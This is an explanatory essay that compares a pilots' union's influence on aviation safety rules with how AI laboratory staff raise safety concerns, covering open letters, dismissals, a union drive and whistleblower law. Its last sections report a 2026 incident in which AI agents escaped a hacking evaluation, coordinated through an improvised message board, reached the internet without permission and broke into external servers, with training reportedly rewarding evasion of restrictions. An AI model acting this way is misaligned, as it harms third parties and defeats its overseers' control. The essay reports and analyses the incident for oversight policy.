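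The FAA dropped the weight rule in 1965 and approved the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but ALPA wanted three. Federal arbitrators made United use three, partly because they thought a third would add to safety while the aircraft was new. Frontier's pilots gave up their third crew member in a 1976 contract. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike over the issue in 1977 and lost two years later. This history comes from McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says instead that Boeing itself required three people on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy.

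In August 1980 the FAA approved another two-pilot jet, the DC-9-80. ALPA threatened a walkout and called it off in March 1981 after an agreement that led to a presidential task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981). President Ronald Reagan appointed John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, to it, along with a NASA test pilot and an Air Force general. They had 120 days, during which they held ten days of public hearings, rode in the cockpits of dozens of flights, and had experts from NASA and the Air Force analyze the data.

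ALPA argued that two pilots could become overloaded in heavy traffic or when equipment failed, and that a third crew member would help them avoid other aircraft. Using reports to NASA's confidential system, ALPA found that two-person crews strayed from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. The task force repeated the analysis and got a similar result. It also looked at near misses in which a three-person crew had seen the other aircraft in time to avoid it. The third crew member had seen it first in 37 percent of these cases. But the reports were voluntary, and the researchers often had to guess how many people were in the cockpit.

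The task force also compiled its own list of 230 accidents to US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980:

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

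Each side could cite a row that supported its position. Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence aboard Boeing 747s explained most of it. The task force also rejected Boeing's claim that its figures showed two-person crews were safer. It objected to ALPA's comparison, which had put turboprops with high accident rates in the same group as two-pilot jets.

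The task force unanimously concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely, that a third was not justified on safety grounds, and that the same would probably be true of the coming Boeing 757 and 767. By then, two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures in US passenger jets.

ALPA dropped its demand for a third crew member. Every large Western airliner designed since then has had a two-pilot cockpit, and the fatal accident rate is now a small fraction of what it was in 1981. Collision-avoidance systems, better engines and better training arrived in the same decades, so the decline doesn't show that removing the flight engineer made flying safer. But if the third person had been essential, the accident rate would have been very unlikely to fall so far.

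McLucas and colleagues did not think the union was acting in bad faith. They said it was a mistake to suppose that one side cared only about jobs and the other only about profit. They noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were as safe, while pilots used to two saw no difference. Habit can therefore lead pilots to the same opinion as self-interest would, and they will hold it sincerely.

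### Retirement age

ALPA has changed sides on the retirement age twice. In 1959 the FAA barred airline pilots from flying after they turned 60. ALPA sued, arguing that the limit was arbitrary and not reasonably related to safety. It lost but kept fighting the rule for two decades.

In November 1980 ALPA's board voted to support the Age 60 rule. *How ALPA Fought, Then Accepted the Age 60 Rule* (Francis, 2005) reprints the resolution. It first states that pilots had planned their careers and pensions around retiring at 60. It then warns that a change could affect "job security, established job equities and promotional opportunities" and lead to new medical standards and examinations. The resolution does not say that pilots over 60 are unsafe. ALPA did argue at the time that no study had reliably shown how to tell whether an older pilot was medically fit to fly.

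An advocacy article, *Why ALPA Supports the Age 60 Rule*, says younger pilots had taken over the union's leadership and wanted to become captains sooner. Francis, writing in ALPA's magazine, partly agrees, saying opposition to the rule faded as younger pilots "eager to advance" joined. Under the seniority system, each captain who retires lets many pilots move up.

ALPA changed sides again on May 24, 2007, when directors with 80.1 percent of the votes backed raising the pilot retirement age to 65 (AviationPros, *Pilots Union Backs 65 as New Retirement Age*). ICAO had begun allowing pilots to fly until 65 the previous November, and the FAA and Congress were preparing to follow. ALPA said it wanted to influence a change that was coming anyway (AIN, 2007, *ALPA Reverses Course Opposition Age 60 Rule*). Many members also had a new reason to work longer, because United and other airlines had ended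 their pension plans in bankruptcy. Southwest and JetBlue, which had pushed hardest for a higher limit, had no traditional pensions (Star-Bulletin, 2007, *Pilots' union now supports age-65 retirement*).

ALPA asked Congress not to apply the higher retirement age retroactively. Under the *Fair Treatment for Experienced Pilots Act* (2007), most pilots who had already turned 60 could return only as new hires, without their old seniority. This protected younger pilots' places on the seniority list and had nothing to do with safety. AVweb reported that ALPA also wanted the FAA to reject ICAO's requirement that a pilot over 60 fly with a younger one. That requirement was a safety precaution, and it would have complicated scheduling for the union's older members.

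ALPA's position had changed much more than the medical evidence. In 1981 the National Institute on Aging found nothing medically special about age 60 but recommended keeping the limit until better data existed. A study for the FAA in the early 1990s suggested that a limit of 63 would be acceptable, though the FAA thought the study's accident analysis was badly flawed. By 2004, FAA researchers were describing the results on age and accidents as mixed.

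In 2025 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents the world's airlines, asked ICAO to raise the age limit to 67, with pilots over 65 flying alongside younger colleagues (FLYING, *Global Airlines Group Proposes Raising Pilot Retirement Age*). IATA argued that the previous increase had caused no problems and that Australia, New Zealand and Canada had no maximum age (Skores, *International Organization rejects increasing mandatory commercial pilot retirement age*). That record is encouraging, but the pilots who keep working past 60 are those who still pass their medical examinations and want to fly, so it is weaker evidence about a typical pilot of that age.

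ICAO's Assembly rejected the proposal. ALPA said the Assembly had confirmed that medical science and the available data did "not support an increase" (ALPA, 2025, *ICAO Rejects Airline Industry Proposal to Raise Pilot Retirement Age*), while IATA emphasized the support for collecting more data. According to FLYING's *What Different Nations Are Saying About Raising Pilot Retirement Age*, the Assembly's technical commission had in fact found the evidence inconclusive and called for more. The risk of a medical problem rises with age, but individuals vary a lot, as ICAO (2025) noted in a presentation.

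ALPA has a good practical objection to the United States raising its age limit alone. American pilots over 65 could not fly to many other countries, so airlines would have to retrain them for domestic routes, where they would displace younger pilots. But the union's medical case for a limit of 65 over 67 is weak, and it has supported a limit of 60, opposed it, and supported 65, each at a time when that position suited most of its members. Its Canadian members already work in a country without an age limit, so ALPA could help settle the question by supporting a study of how the older ones perform.

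### The 1,500-hour rule

The 1981 task force that rejected the third crew member also recommended that copilots hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which only captains then needed. Congress required this in the 2010 law it passed after the Colgan crash. The certificate normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, while copilots could previously start with a commercial certificate and about 250 hours. When the FAA put the law into effect in 2013, it allowed 750 hours for military pilots and 1,000 for graduates of approved four-year aviation programs.

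Both Colgan pilots had flown far more than 1,500 hours, so the rule would not have kept either out of the cockpit. The law also led to a required course for the certificate, with simulator training on stalls, which addressed what went wrong at Colgan much more directly. If copilots have become safer since 2013, the course may have contributed more than the hours requirement.

The best-known research on flight hours is the Pilot Source Study, a series that examined the training records of new regional airline pilots. In the first study, published in 2010, pilots hired with between 500 and 1,000 hours were among the best performers, as were graduates of accredited university programs. A later study found that pilots hired after the law took effect needed more extra training than those hired before. It is plausible that 1,200 hours of teaching beginners in small aircraft in good weather does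 little to prepare someone for an airliner. But pilots who do better in training are not necessarily safer on the job, and airlines may have been hiring weaker applicants because they had fewer to choose from. Many of the researchers worked at universities that train pilots and would benefit if a degree counted for more than hours.

The rule made pilots harder to hire. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that 11 of the 12 regional airlines it interviewed had trouble finding enough qualified pilots. ALPA replied that there were enough pilots, but that airlines paid too little to attract them. Many regional copilots had been starting on little more than $20,000 a year, and their pay later rose several times over. The two accounts are compatible, because a rule that makes pilots scarce also makes airlines pay them more. The burden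 fell largely on aspiring pilots, who had to spend a year or two building flight hours and were not yet ALPA members.

ALPA credits the 2010 law with much of the improvement in airline safety since the Colgan crash. Regional airlines point out that European airlines hire copilots with around 200 hours after intensive training and also have very good safety records. As with Part 117, the accident record is not enough to determine who is right, because several rules changed at about the same time. The requirement for a higher certificate has independent support going back to 1981, but the case for exactly 1,500 hours is weak. A fair trial would let some airlines hire copilots with fewer hours from closely supervised programs and compare their flight data with everyone else's. In 2022 Republic Airways asked to do roughly this with graduates of its own academy. ALPA opposed the request, and the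 FAA refused it.

### One pilot in the cockpit

ALPA's campaign "Safety Starts with 2" opposes any reduction below two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed starting the reduction with long flights, which now carry three or four pilots so that some can sleep. Under their plan, called extended minimum crew operations, two pilots would take off and land together, but one would sleep during part of the cruise while the other flew alone. Manufacturers argue that aircraft are already highly automated and that new equipment, procedures and training could make up for the missing pilot. European rules already let a pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, but the new rest periods would last about two and a half hours.

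The European regulator, EASA, commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this would be as safe as having two pilots awake. They reviewed the science, surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and ran experiments in two flight simulators. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equal level of safety. They found several problems:

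- A colleague notices that a pilot has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average. The available sensors are less accurate, especially when a pilot is only partly impaired.
- People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The trial procedure kept a woken pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most crews in one of the experiments had difficulty following it during an emergency.
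- Nobody checks the work of a pilot flying alone. In one simulated emergency, the pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the mistake stood until the other pilot came back.
- Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, and the pilot flying alone could not leave the seat.

The study has limits. The sleep experiment included few pilots and did not find that crews performed worse when one member had just woken. Manufacturers withheld details of some planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how much those systems would help. It was reasonable to count the missing details against the manufacturers, because they wanted the rule changed.

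The researchers expected little economic benefit from having one pilot during cruise, because they assumed that the limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. But the idea is meant to reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights, so airlines would have good reason to seek looser limits once regulators had accepted it.

EASA has paused its work on single-pilot operations but has not abandoned it. The agency says it needs more research and new technology before it can recommend going further (AIN, 2025, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*). It is now concentrating on "Smart Cockpits". ALPA warns in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure to remove a pilot continues.

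The independent evidence supports ALPA, but the union claims more than that evidence shows. ALPA's *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* says the risks of flying with one pilot "far outweigh any potential benefits". The European study found that nobody had shown single-pilot flying to be safe enough with today's cockpits, which leaves open whether better cockpits could make it so. ALPA's page also reports that 80 percent of people polled want two pilots. That may matter to an airline selling tickets, but passengers have no way to know how many pilots a flight needs.

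Many of ALPA's arguments for keeping two pilots are ones it made for a third crew member in 1981, such as workload and the chance that a pilot falls ill. The big difference is that the 1981 task force could study millions of airline flights by two-person crews, while no large passenger jet has flown regular service with one pilot at the controls for hours at a time. Going from two pilots to one also removes all cross-checking by another person, which going from three to two did not.

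ALPA's members lose nothing by opposing single-pilot flying, so outsiders can infer little from how firmly the union opposes it. In 1981 the union at least conceded that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary. It could now say what would persuade it to accept one pilot during cruise, for example a monitoring system that detects partial incapacitation as reliably as a second pilot does. If a manufacturer then met that standard and ALPA still objected, outsiders could reasonably conclude that the union was protecting jobs.

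### Do unionized workplaces have fewer accidents?

Most studies comparing accident rates in workplaces with and without unions have found no clear safety benefit from unions. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) lists such research on construction, manufacturing, forest products and public employees, but none on airlines.

A similar comparison of airlines with and without pilots' unions would be difficult. Nearly all large US airlines have one, fatal crashes are too rare to compare usefully, and ALPA's work on national rules also protects passengers on airlines without a union. JetBlue had no fatal crash in its 14 years without a pilots' union, but several unionized airlines also had none in those years.

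Morantz's study of coal mines is the closest good comparison. It uses quarterly records of injuries and hours worked at 2,645 underground mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Morantz used a statistical model suited to counts of rare events and adjusted for factors such as mine size, age, productivity, location and past injuries. Some versions of the model also included confidential data on geology and mining methods.

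Unionized mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations, and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths (95 percent confidence intervals). The range for deaths is wide because there were only 353, 75 of them in unionized mines.

The unionized mines, however, reported about 35 percent more injuries of other kinds, such as strains that develop over time. Morantz thinks this is mainly a difference in reporting. A miner can hide a sore back from a hostile manager much more easily than a mine can hide a death. If so, a simple count of all injuries would make unions look harmful partly because their members feel safe enough to report injuries. Pilots' voluntary safety reports are hard to interpret for the same reason.

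The study cannot prove that unions caused the difference. Only about 6 percent of the mines gained or lost a union during the period, and many of those were going through upheavals that could have affected safety anyway. Union miners were also generally older, and Morantz could not adjust for age or experience at each mine. But if dangerous mines are more likely to unionize, as most researchers believe, the true benefit could be larger than the estimate.

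The benefit was greatest at large mines, and for traumatic injuries it appeared only after the late 1990s. Studies of the 1970s, a period of frequent strikes, mostly found either no benefit or more injuries at unionized mines. Perhaps a union needs enough members to staff a safety committee, and good enough relations with the employer for the committee to do its work.

The mine workers' union has safety committees that carry out their own inspections and accompany government inspectors. Under one major contract, they can close a dangerous section of a mine. Pilots' unions do comparable work through their safety committees and reporting programs, so they plausibly prevent accidents too. But Morantz measured what unions achieve in the workplace, so a regulator cannot use her results to judge whether a union is right about retirement age or crew size.

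### Advice from people with a stake

Mixed motives are a poor reason to ignore pilots' unions. They know things that regulators need to know, and they have an economic reason to pay for research that nobody else would do. ALPA searched two years of confidential reports for evidence that two-person crews made more mistakes. The task force checked the results and decided against the union. But it accepted some of the pilots' other concerns, recommending that the FAA add working airline pilots to its certification teams and give priority to collision-avoidance systems.

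But these motives are a good reason not to let a union decide. Pilots can say with authority what happens in a cockpit when one of them falls ill or an autopilot fails, but they have much less authority on how many hours a beginner needs or what age is too old, and their careers depend most on those questions. The decision should go to someone who gains nothing from the answer and can demand data from the manufacturer, the airline and the union. EASA's researchers were independent but could not make manufacturers describe their systems.

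Regulators should also give a union's advice more weight when it goes against its members' interests. Such cases are rare, because union leaders have to win elections. Pilots' unions, for example, accepted routine monitoring of their members' flight data, but only with strong protections, and they still oppose cockpit video. When a proposal would bring in more dues and better pay, a regulator should consider the union's argument but look for evidence from other sources.

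## How AI laboratory staff raise safety concerns now

Technical staff at AI laboratories also know things that regulators need to know, but no recognized union represents them. Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier laboratory. Staff at other laboratories have to raise concerns inside the company, sign open letters, talk to outside evaluators when their employer allows it, or resign.

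### Inside the companies

Several laboratories began as research groups in which scientists argued openly, and some researchers still criticize their employers in internal messages and on social media. This criticism sometimes gets results. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had publicly criticized. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) traces the dispute through the company's internal Slack messages.

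Employees also told Curi that they had helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. OpenAI said its policy positions ultimately depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. Executives had other reasons to change course, because public hostility to AI was growing and some regulation seemed inevitable.

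The researchers with the most influence are the ones the company most needs to keep. In 2025, competition for talent pushed a few pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An ordinary engineer has much less power over executives and may have a lot of unvested stock to lose.

Staff can also use formal channels. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy to a designated officer, and a route to the board if the complaint was about that officer. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it. These channels are more useful when managers don't know about a problem than when they know about it and have decided to go ahead.

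### Open letters

Employees have signed protest letters for years. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse in 2019, and Palantir took it over.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned that AI companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, The Spokesman-Review reported. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization.

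Employee letters opposing military work have had little success since Maven. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* lists several failures. Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI opposed the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees then asked their chief executive not to offer the company's AI for classified work. Google signed a classified deal anyway, letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful purpose".

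The largest letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the US government to back work with other countries on technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", though they do not ask for a slowdown now.

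The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on July 28 and soon had 1,171, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

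Signing was fairly safe for junior staff because so many executives had also signed. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what employees can do when their managers disagree with them. The signatories made a request of the government but did not ask their own employers for anything.

### Resignations

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices. According to *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a personal essay critical of the AI safety movement, Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives large models most of their abilities. Several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's concerns. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety.

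A resignation gets attention partly because it involves a personal sacrifice. But a researcher can resign only once, and a contributor to the online discussion *what if ai safety employees unionised* points out that people who resign give up all their bargaining power with the company. They also stop learning what is happening inside it, so their warnings are soon out of date.

### Outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

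Laboratories let some outside organizations test their models or investigate incidents. One is METR, an independent nonprofit. OpenAI brought it in to investigate a July 2026 incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, an AI development hub. METR published a detailed report in late August.

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

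The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

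On October 9, OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the matter a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), but did not say what information the three had mishandled.

Both accounts can be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigator. OpenAI needs such rules, since details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was protecting security or avoiding embarrassment. An independent reviewer with access to the messages could probably settle this quickly.

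The researchers also said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the rules. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The drive began after February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. The pledge dated from the protests over Project Maven.

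In April 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, makes clear that the whole staff did not vote, though some reports said that DeepMind's UK staff had voted to unionize. Most people who join a union want it recognized, so the result is weak evidence of what staff outside the union want.

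In early May the workers wrote to management asking it to recognize the CWU and another union, Unite, and gave it 10 working days to agree or accept mediated talks. They had four main demands:

- Google should stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using its AI.
- It should restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance.
- It should set up an independent ethics oversight body.
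- Each employee should have the right to refuse to work on a project on moral grounds.

The workers said they might hold protests and "research strikes" if Google refused. Lovely explains that in a research strike, staff would hold back work likely to improve products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant, but continue minor updates so that managers would not notice.

Google answered that it valued "constructive dialogue with employees". In April it had defended its government work but said AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google then met the unions, but the CWU's John Chadfield said management had sent human resources staff who treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise".

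On November 12, the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind the company. DeepMind said it had listened to the union's supporters and opponents and acted in good faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a report in WIRED.

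The unions would represent about 1,000 people. A WIRED reporter who saw the application gives that figure for staff in "product-focused roles", and Nolan had given the same number in May. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200, but also uses that number for the whole London office, which may explain the difference.

On December 1, Steinhorn wrote that the staff would vote soon but gave no date. The union needs more votes for than against, and its supporters hope over half of eligible staff will vote.

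Even if the union wins recognition, it may not be able to make Google discuss military contracts. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind maintains they can legally negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. The company has a strong case, because British law requires an employer forced to recognize a union to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Anything else needs the employer's agreement. The union could still use recognition to press for more, and a right to refuse certain projects is closer to an ordinary working condition than the cancellation of a contract would be.

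A separate union, Prospect, is recruiting across Google's UK workforce of more than 7,000. In November it signed an agreement on access to the company's offices, days after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI.

The DeepMind organizers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in the UK will copy them. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic were interested, particularly because they worried about corporate governance. There is also a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. In November, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that laboratory staff should organize. Some supporters think they need to act soon because researchers will lose their bargaining power if AI can do their jobs.

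### DeepMind's non-disparagement clause

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who supported the union, resigned over what she saw as too little human oversight in the company's military contracts. She then published DeepMind's employment agreement, which bars researchers for life from sharing negative opinions of the company. Liguori says no other frontier laboratory has a clause this restrictive.

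After her campaign, the company was looking to revise the clause, including for people who had already signed it, according to Steinhorn's account, which is sympathetic to the union. Until it does, former employees have to consider whether even general criticism of DeepMind's safety work could lead to a lawsuit. British law already makes such a clause unenforceable against a whistleblower's protected disclosure, but most criticism of an employer does not qualify.

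### Whistleblower law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

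The act protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models and comes across a danger might not qualify, although other California laws protect workers who report illegal conduct. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with the problem. METR is none of these, so the act doesn't clearly protect someone who gives METR information without permission.

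The European Union's protection is broader in some ways. Since August 2, 2026, its general whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. They can report to a public authority without telling the company first, and they can go public if the authority fails to act in time or the danger is imminent. But they need reasonable grounds to think the company has broken the law, and an AI system can be dangerous without breaking any rule.

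US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who tell their employer, a federal agency or Congress about violations of federal law, security weaknesses or substantial dangers to the public. Workers could complain to the Labor Department about retaliation, and could not sign these rights away in an employment contract. The bill would fill an important gap by protecting workers who report dangers that are neither illegal nor catastrophic.

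### Standing, continuity and access to facts

All of these laws protect the person who gives a warning, but they give staff no formal role in the response. A company's promise may not give them such a role either. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to an independent ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Lovely reports that the board met only once, in 2015.

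No one has the job of pursuing a concern after the person who raised it leaves. Coxon and Liguori resigned, and Korbak, Balesni and Wang were fired, so five of the people who spoke most openly in 2026 can no longer see what their former employers are doing. The signatories of an open letter have no staff or budget to check whether anyone acted on it.

Staff who remain at the company may know the facts but be unable to share them, and an outside evaluator can examine only what the company agrees to show it. The three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation, and employees could not have required an investigation.

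## Whether AI laboratory staff could hold a similar safety role

A pilots' union takes part in accident investigations because Congress created the NTSB and the NTSB invites it, but the union cannot order an investigation. Much of the pilots' safety role depends on laws and agencies that the AI industry lacks. The rest depends on pilots' own position, which is weaker than that of AI researchers in some respects and stronger in others.

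### Danger, licenses and the power to refuse

Pilots can die in the crashes they fail to prevent, so passengers can assume that the captain wants to land safely. AI researchers would suffer along with everyone else in a worldwide catastrophe, but when their systems cause smaller accidents, the victims are usually strangers. Many researchers also own stock that could rise if their company releases a better model sooner, so the public has less reason to assume that a researcher with a lot of unvested stock wants to delay a release.

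Researchers also need no license. A pilot who obeys an illegal order can lose the right to fly for any airline, while a researcher who helps release a dangerous model risks little more than their current job. Legislators could require a license, but examiners would have to agree on what a competent AI researcher should know, and that changes from year to year. A license would also make researchers scarcer, so it would raise the same suspicions as the 1,500-hour rule for copilots.

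Researchers also don't have anything like a captain's legal authority to refuse a flight. A US workplace safety rule protects some employees who refuse a task because they reasonably believe it could kill or seriously injure them. But that rule deals with danger to the employee, so it would probably not protect someone who refused to train a model that might hurt the public.

### Scarce skills

*The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* (Andrias, 2026) argues that engineers who build generative AI have more power than they may realize, because they are expensive to hire and train and difficult to replace. This gives them a big advantage over pilots, since an airline can usually replace one captain with another, while a laboratory may have only a few people who fully understand how it trains its best model. Researchers can also join a competitor without starting at the bottom,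 as a pilot would have to. This makes a threat to leave more believable, but it also gives them less reason to spend years fixing problems at their current employer.

Leaving can still be very hard on laboratory staff. They usually give up their unvested stock, and those on H-1B visas, a US permit for skilled foreign workers, generally have at most 60 days to find a new sponsor. Laboratory staff could strike much sooner than pilots because they would not have to go through years of mediation first. But a US employer can permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions.

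Researchers may also lose their bargaining power to the systems they are building. Lovely expects it to disappear once AI can fully automate AI research. By June 2026, Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to Fortune (2026). Writing code is only part of research, but the trend suggests that a union AI researchers founded now might not have as much time as ALPA had. ALPA needed three years to win its first legal limit on flying hours and seven to get an independent accident investigator.

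### One union for competing companies

ALPA represents pilots at about 40 airlines, so it can compare their practices and press for the same rule everywhere. It organized pilots one airline at a time, and US law would let an AI union organize one company at a time too. But Andrias writes that employers can delay recognition for months or years with legal challenges, and that the penalties for illegally firing organizers are very weak. Only 1.3 percent of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union. Each company is also required to bargain only with its own employees. Andrias thinks this suits AI badly because contractors, data labelers and cloud workers at many firms contribute to the same system.

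Some of the most respected researchers could not join a union because the National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors, roughly defined as people who use their own judgment to hire, fire, discipline or direct others. Someone who only divides up technical tasks might not count as a supervisor, but a research director probably would.

The law requires a company to bargain over pay, hours and other conditions of employment. A laboratory would probably call training a larger model a business decision and refuse to discuss it, much as DeepMind does with military contracts in Britain.

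Antitrust law is another obstacle. It generally exempts unions that bargain over pay and conditions, but in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a union can lose this exemption by joining with companies to restrict a market. If several laboratories and a union agreed to delay new models, a court might find the agreement illegal even if its purpose was to prevent a disaster. Congress could remove this risk by authorizing such agreements.

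### How OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face came to light

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what happens when no public agency investigates AI accidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using such a board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, which tested the models' hacking skills.

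The attack began on July 11. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on July 21. It said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee a review. The security company CrowdStrike had advised OpenAI since early in its response, and OpenAI later brought in two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research.

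METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its investigation at OpenAI. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days there and interviewed nine researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The company's response and planned fixes were also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except the general terms of the engagement, but METR said nothing important was removed without the report noting it.

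METR's investigators acknowledged that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. OpenAI deserves credit for giving them more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did, and for twice inviting them back when they found gaps. But unlike the NTSB, an investigator who depends on an invitation has to worry about whether there will be another.

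### What a party system would have changed

If a public agency with the NTSB's powers had investigated instead, it could have named OpenAI, Hugging Face, the maker of the software the agents exploited, and an organization representing OpenAI's technical staff as parties to the investigation. The agency would have decided which events to examine and which facts to publish.

Staff representatives would have been especially useful in examining how OpenAI trained the agents. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they worked together, but METR could not pursue the question because it was out of scope. According to Axios, OpenAI later found in its own report that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions. In a party system, researchers who knew the training methods could have joined the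 group studying them and recorded any objections in its notes.

Staff representatives could also have helped explain the June 27 decision. The staff on call may not have known what their colleagues had seen in May, or may have worried about interrupting an important test. Employees might admit either more readily to a colleague than to a manager. But the representatives would also want to protect the people who made the decision, as ALPA protected the crew of USAir Flight 5050, so the agency would have to do the analysis itself, as the NTSB does.

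A public investigation would have been slower. METR and OpenAI both published reports on August 26, less than seven weeks after the attack, while NTSB investigations often take a year or more. In that time, a laboratory may replace the model and much of the software around it, so an AI investigator would need to publish preliminary facts within weeks.

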